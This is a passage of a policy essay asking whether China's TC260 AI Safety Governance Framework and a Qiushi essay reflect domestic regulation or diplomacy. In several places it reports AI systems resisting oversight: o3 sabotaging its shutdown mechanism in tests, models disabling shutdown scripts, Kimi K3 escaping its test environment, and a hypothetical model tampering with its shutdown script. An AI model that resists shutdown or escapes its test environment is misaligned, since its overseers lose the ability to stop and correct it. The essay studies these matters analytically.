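In version 2.0, TC260 wrote that it had created version 1.0 to implement the Initiative and promote consensus among governments, as Sheehan and Singer point out. The CAC was also using the Initiative at home, although this stated purpose sounds like foreign policy. In early November 2023, about two weeks after Xi's announcement, senior CAC official Gao Lin addressed TC260's standards meeting. According to SESEC, Gao proposed using the Initiative to guide the development of standards and promoting it at major events and in international exchanges. Citing the Initiative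 was therefore a normal way for TC260 to justify its work, whether its readers were Chinese or foreign.

TC260 published official English translations of the first two versions, so it clearly wanted foreign readers. That doesn't by itself show a diplomatic purpose, because translations cost little and foreign companies operating in China need them too. The science ministry's expert committee also had its principles translated in 2019. Proposals that only governments could carry out together would be better evidence. There are a few, such as sharing information about new AI threats, but most of the advice is for developers, operators and Chinese agencies.

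The framework also binds no one, but voluntary guidance can still serve domestic policy. A government that wanted credit abroad without any burden at home would certainly prefer guidance to law. Chinese authorities, however, often use guidance to prepare for binding rules, and nobody considers the American risk framework, which is also voluntary, to be foreign policy. Version 3.0 also gives companies reasons to follow it inside China. The law scholar Wen Yuheng regards it as a yardstick for regulators, though it has no legal force, and told CCTV News that companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers.

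### The evidence for domestic policy

TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, which Sheehan and Singer call "a thoroughly domestic event". At the UN General Assembly the following week, China instead presented its "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative". Sheehan and Singer describe the initiative as a rather vague call for other countries to copy China's plan for spreading AI through the economy. The General Assembly would have been a much better place to present version 2.0 if diplomats had wanted to impress the world with China's work on safety.

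The timing of version 3.0 is more ambiguous. TC260 published it on 14 September 2026, shortly before the United States and China were due to discuss AI. But it had also published versions 1.0 and 2.0 in September of the previous two years, so the date can be explained without the talks. If the aim was publicity abroad, it did not work immediately. A Reuters explainer in The Straits Times that day, on how China was preparing for AI to escape human control, covered versions 1.0 and 2.0 but not 3.0.

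The drafters are also mostly people who write or apply technical rules. TC260 issued version 2.0 together with China's computer emergency response centre, which also belongs to the CAC. The acknowledgements list government-linked technical bodies, universities and research laboratories, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. This is good evidence that the text has a use at home, but China relies on some of the same experts in international discussions. For example, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) recounts that Xue Lan, whose committee wrote the Ethical Norms, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in writing a 2023 paper that warned of human extinction.

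The strongest evidence that the framework guides policy at home is the standards that followed it, especially the draft on risk grading. The evidence is weaker for content labels, because binding rules on those came first, and weakest for loss of control, because China's main safety test for chatbots has no questions about it. The case for domestic influence is therefore strongest for the parts of the framework that foreigners discuss least. A sceptic could accept that the grading scheme is real policy and still suspect that the warnings about runaway AI are diplomacy.

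The Fudan report also supports the domestic reading. Yao Xu and colleagues list version 2.0 under China's policies at home, and the Action Plan, the "AI+" initiative and WAICO under its policy abroad. Elsewhere, they argue that China and the United States both settle their testing systems, compliance templates and risk categories at home before promoting them to other countries, to gain the advantage of moving early.

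If they are right, the two readings are compatible, because domestic use would make the diplomacy more effective. China could more easily persuade Pakistan to adopt a grading scheme that Chinese power companies already use than one that nobody uses.

The wording of the documents fits this account. The phrase about human control passed from the Ethical Norms to Xi's Initiative, and TC260 later used it too. Sheehan takes its inclusion in the Initiative as endorsement by the top leadership. Ten months after TC260 added "derivative" risks to its "inherent" ones, Xi told the World AI Conference that the authorities should pay close attention to intrinsic and derivative risks, The Straits Times reports. Speechwriters and standards drafters may just share a stock of official phrases, but China's leaders were at least describing to foreigners the same set of risks that its technical bodies were working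 on.

### Sheehan and Singer's judgement

In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was primarily domestic. They saw it as a roadmap that the Chinese bureaucracy can build on to create new standards and other regulatory tools. They thought it also lets China lead by example and offer other countries a "Chinese approach", but does not prepare for any specific international agreement.

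Later events have mostly supported Sheehan and Singer. TC260 has since published its draft grading standard, and the longest new part of version 3.0 is practical advice on AI agents. But their judgement is about who the document is for, and they had two reservations about what those readers would do with it.

Political control over what people read and write has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Sheehan and Singer expect this to continue, with attention to weapons and loss of control over AI added to it. They also say it is unclear how the party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 of the framework. A local official with few staff could spend the whole year on illegal content and not address the other risks.

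The other reservation is that China still gives more weight to development than to risk, "in both rhetoric and practice". Officials hope that standards and model evaluations will provide enough protection without burdensome regulation. Sheehan and Singer consider the standards immature and think China's evaluation of the most dangerous risks lags behind that of the United States. In his 2024 article, Sheehan quotes a party slogan that policy advisers often use: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." An official who believes this can present almost any delay to a model as a security threat.

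The balance could also shift. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, July 2025) describes Chinese AI policy as a cycle between control and growth that depends on how China sees its economy and its technological position. A weak economy or a wider American lead could therefore make safety a lower priority again. TC260 expanded its warnings in version 3.0, but a standards committee can easily add a paragraph. A change in priorities would show up sooner in how strictly regulators apply the rules.

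### Chinese supporters and sceptics

Comments by Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, support both readings. In a Chinese explainer that Sheehan and Singer cite, he regards the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important changes in version 2.0, because it brought existential risks into policy. Quoted by Jiang in the English-language China Daily, he discusses the framework's international value, comparing its approach to labelling with those of the United States and the European Union and calling the framework a "China solution" for global governance.

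Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory also welcomed version 2.0 for going beyond "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation". He described its higher aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He evidently saw no need to choose between these aims, but a measure that serves social stability, such as deleting reports of a strike, may do nothing for human survival.

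Both men were explaining the framework sympathetically. Their comments are good evidence of how the CAC wanted people to understand the text, but much weaker evidence that any official has changed a decision because of it.

Not everyone in China shares their concern about extreme risks. At the 2024 World AI Conference, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AGI a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted to shift research urgently towards safety. Yet in 2021 Gao had co-written a paper arguing that a self-improving AGI would lead to catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. His positions are consistent, since a danger can be both severe and distant, but a ministry told that the danger is distant will probably spend its money on something else.

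Gao's opinion matters because he sits on high-level advisory bodies and has led a study session for the Politburo, the party's top policymaking group. More generally, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the views of three prominent researchers, argues that intellectuals help to inspire and frame Chinese policy, and that not all of it comes from Xi.

Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan take a middle position. They report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 percent of runs in one test, and they want governments to agree on red lines for "intolerable" risks, including highly autonomous systems that escape control. But they also worry that, without an agreed way to recognise AGI, a government might miss its arrival, or might tighten the rules after a false alarm and lose the economic benefits.

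Other objections are about motives. According to a headline in The Straits Times, the state newspaper Global Times accused the American company Anthropic of using a "Cold War" tactic by calling for AI to slow down. A Chinese reader could fear runaway AI and still suspect that a slowdown proposed by the leading country would preserve its lead. According to Channel NewsAsia, the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is powerful but governable. This is consistent with the Safety Governance Framework, which pairs each risk with a measure to address it and so assumes that people can manage AI.

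Chinese companies may think similarly. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that they have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, "a very plain idea". In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also raised the prospect of recursive self-improvement and said it might escape human control.

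### Foreign responses to version 3.0

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said in 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that version 3.0 clearly identified some of the problems, including loss of control and malicious use, and pointed in a positive direction. He wanted China to develop the work further and have more exchanges with other countries, many of which know little about it.

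Miailhe was speaking to a Chinese news outlet during a forum in China, an occasion that encourages politeness. His more useful comment was that countries still lack a shared way of classifying AI risks and responding to them, and need to agree on how to identify incidents, assess systems and assign responsibility. TC260 has addressed much of this at the national level. Miailhe wants China and the United States to start with monitoring and responding to incidents, and then bring in other countries.

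Western commentary was cooler when version 3.0 came out in mid-September, though it was about Chinese attitudes in general. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), published in The Straits Times the day after the release, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was less afraid of rogue agents than of people using AI to tear society apart. China had just dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering". Thorbecke thought a country that wants to lead in AI should still work with others on the threats both sides recognise.

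Thorbecke's description of Beijing's priorities is plausible, but the contrast is too sharp if it suggests that officials ignore rogue agents. Only a day earlier, TC260 had published examples of models that disabled shutdown scripts. Officials can reject an American company's prediction of extinction and still want to know why an agent broke out of a test environment.

### The Qiushi essay

Two months later, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, used language much closer to Silicon Valley's. On 16 November 2026, it published an essay under the name Qing Yuan on the practical challenges of global AI governance. According to *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and could even threaten human survival.

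According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The party press had discussed the subject before, in January, when People's Daily published a conversation with Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. But Zeng is a scientist with well-known views, whereas Qing Yuan wrote in the party's theoretical journal and built the essay around Xi's July speech.

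There are several reasons to read the essay cautiously. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese term 智能爆发 can also refer more loosely to a "burst" of intelligence, although the next clause, on goals that diverge from human expectations, makes the stronger meaning more likely. Qing Yuan also does not call for slowing down.

The warning is also a single sentence, at the end of a paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The rest of the essay is largely about inequality between countries and the weakness of international institutions. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of venture capital in the industry, and criticises countries that stretch the idea of national security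 to justify export controls.

Qing Yuan wants firm red lines, and laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, in wording that closely follows TC260's. But Qing Yuan also argues that each country should choose its own model of governance, and that cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, rather than with the danger the essay describes as a threat to human survival. Rivalry, Qing Yuan writes, makes progress difficult on joint risk assessment and the control of military AI.

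The essay fits the diplomatic reading better than the Safety Governance Framework does, because its subject is international and it came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting was short and added little detail.

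On the other hand, Qiushi's main readers are party officials, whom a negotiator has no need to impress. The party may have wanted to prepare them for an agreement with Washington, though nobody has shown this. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the warning sentence word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract that leaves out the remedies.

### Whose control is at stake

When Chinese officials say that AI must stay under human control, they may be worried about machines that nobody can stop, or about technology that weakens the Communist Party. Sheehan and Singer connect the two when they write of AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". Even a leadership that cares only about its own power has a reason to prevent AI that nobody can control, so a political motive does not rule out concern about the technology.

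Employment policy has a similar mix of motives. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that officials fear AI will put people out of work and are also increasingly worried about public anxiety. Retraining call-centre workers addresses both concerns, while censoring articles about redundancies addresses only public anxiety. Separating the two motives in AI safety likewise requires looking for measures that serve only one of them.

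The best evidence so far of a separate concern about AI itself comes from the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years. In July 2024 it called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Sheehan notes that this call appears in a passage on public safety, near food, medicines and biological hazards, while generative AI content is covered elsewhere. The party leadership was evidently thinking of something other than censorship. But an official explainer connected the call with jobs, privacy and international relations and did not mention runaway systems, so it is unclear what the leaders had in mind.

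Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put the threat to political control first in a list of six AI risks. The list appeared in his essay for the CAC's journal, dated the day before version 3.0 came out. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first risk was a direct threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen runs the secret police, so his ranking may not be typical of the government, but he published it in the journal of the regulator that oversees TC260.

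Official statements cannot take the question much further, because both motives produce the same sentence about human control. Actions would be more informative:

| What to look for | Why it would suggest concern about AI itself | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| A required test for resisting shutdown or deceiving testers | It would catch a dangerous model that never says anything political | In guidance, but not in the main test for chatbots |
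| Rules for models that companies use only internally | The public cannot read what these models write | The generative AI measures leave them out |
| Outside checks on AI used by the police, the army and state companies | They would limit the party's own instruments | Talk of human involvement in military decisions, without public details |
| An official order to delay a model that is politically obedient but dangerous | It would cost money and bring no political benefit | No known case; Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 voluntarily |
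| Reports to foreign governments on failures of Chinese models | They would be embarrassing and would help others prepare | No known case |

A new institution with real powers would also count. In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching for such an institution and for regulations requiring developers to take the tests that Chinese laboratories have designed. China has since created an association of existing institutes, but it cannot require companies to take tests. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has.

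Other actions would suggest political control. Suppose regulators cited "loss of control" to ban an open-weight model that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and in the same month approved a far more capable model that avoids the subject but has tampered with its shutdown script. They would be using the language of AI safety to protect the party. If they approved the first model and held back the second, the decision would be hard to explain except as concern about losing control of the model.

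The checks on the state's own systems would be the most convincing, because a party that wanted only to protect its power would have little reason to accept them. They are also the hardest for outsiders to observe, since the army and the police keep their systems secret. Reports on failures would be easier to verify. Britain's AI Security Institute found in August 2026 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had got out of its testing environment. If a Chinese agency published a similar finding about a Chinese model, naming the company and giving enough detail for others to repeat the test, rivals could use it against Chinese products and the party would gain nothing politically.
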